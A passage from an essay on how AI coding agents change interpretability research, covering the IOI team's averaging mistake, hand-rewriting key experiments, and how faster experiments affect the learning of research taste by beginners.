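The IOI team's misleading ablation is the kind of problem P8 meant. A researcher who wrote the line that picks the prompts to average over knows there was a choice, and might think of it when the heads that detect repetition seem to do nothing. If an agent wrote that line, the researcher sees only a surprising plot. But writing the code doesn't guarantee the insight, since the team presumably knew how its own code worked and still got the average wrong at first.

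P8's point applies only to new methods. Coding a tenth path-patching sweep would have taught the IOI team very little, so a team can safely hand most plotting and repeated sweeps to an agent. The risk is greatest with the first implementation of a method, which an agent can now write in minutes and which looks just like routine code.

An agent can also list the decisions it made, which a researcher can read in less time than it takes to write the code. But the list includes only the decisions that the agent recognised as decisions. As a stricter safeguard, Nanda suggests rewriting the key experiments by hand before publishing if an AI wrote most of the code. He suggests this to catch bugs, but it would also show the researcher the assumptions in the code. Rewriting would use up some of the time saved, but only for the few experiments that the conclusions depend on.

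One Anthropic employee reports that on days when everything breaks for no clear reason, they realise they "have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, but it describes the situation P8 wanted to avoid.

### Fast and slow feedback

Nanda sorts the skills of interpretability research by how quickly a learner gets feedback. Writing, running and debugging experiments gives feedback within minutes or hours. Feedback on prioritising experiments, or on deciding when to abandon a direction, takes weeks. For coming up with good research ideas, which he considers the core of research taste, it takes months. He advises beginners to start with the skills that give fast feedback, in small projects of one to five days, and not to worry about taste yet.

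Faster experiments should speed up some of the slow lessons. In the one-in-20 example, a researcher working 40 hours a week tests 4 hypotheses a week without agents and about 14 with them, and so has more than three times as many chances to learn which guesses tend to be right. The first success comes after about a week and a half on average instead of five weeks. Whole projects also end sooner, so a researcher sees the results of more choices of topic in a career.

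Agents do little to speed up feedback on whether a result matters, because that depends on other people building on it. A researcher may learn within a week that a hypothesis about an attention head is right, but it can take years to find out whether anyone needed the result. Faster experiments therefore train a researcher to predict what will work more than to judge what is worth doing. The IOI project shows how much these can differ, since the team's analysis succeeded but Nanda's own group has since moved away from that style of work.

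Agents could also leave beginners with too little practice. New researchers used to spend months writing and debugging code, and got a sense of what models do along the way. If agents do all of that work, beginners have to start on the skills that are slow to learn without the quicker ones they build on. Nanda warns that agents which write whole programs are tempting but bad for learning, and tells beginners to write the code themselves when they are learning a new library. But he also says that the junior researchers he supervises improved strikingly within about six months, and attributes a good part of this to better language models. He said this in 2025, when the tools left much more of the work to the user, and he was describing how much the researchers achieved, which may not match how much they learned.

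No study seems to have followed researchers for long enough to show which effect is larger. It probably depends on whether the researcher or the agent makes the guess. A researcher who writes down what they expect before the agent runs each test checks their own judgement about 14 times a week. If the agent chooses the hypothesis, runs the test and summarises the result, the researcher gets through just as many tests but practises judgement very little. Researchers have time to make their own predictions now that 71% of working hours go to judgement, but they are under constant pressure to leave the guessing to the agent, because those are the hours a busy team will most want to cut next.
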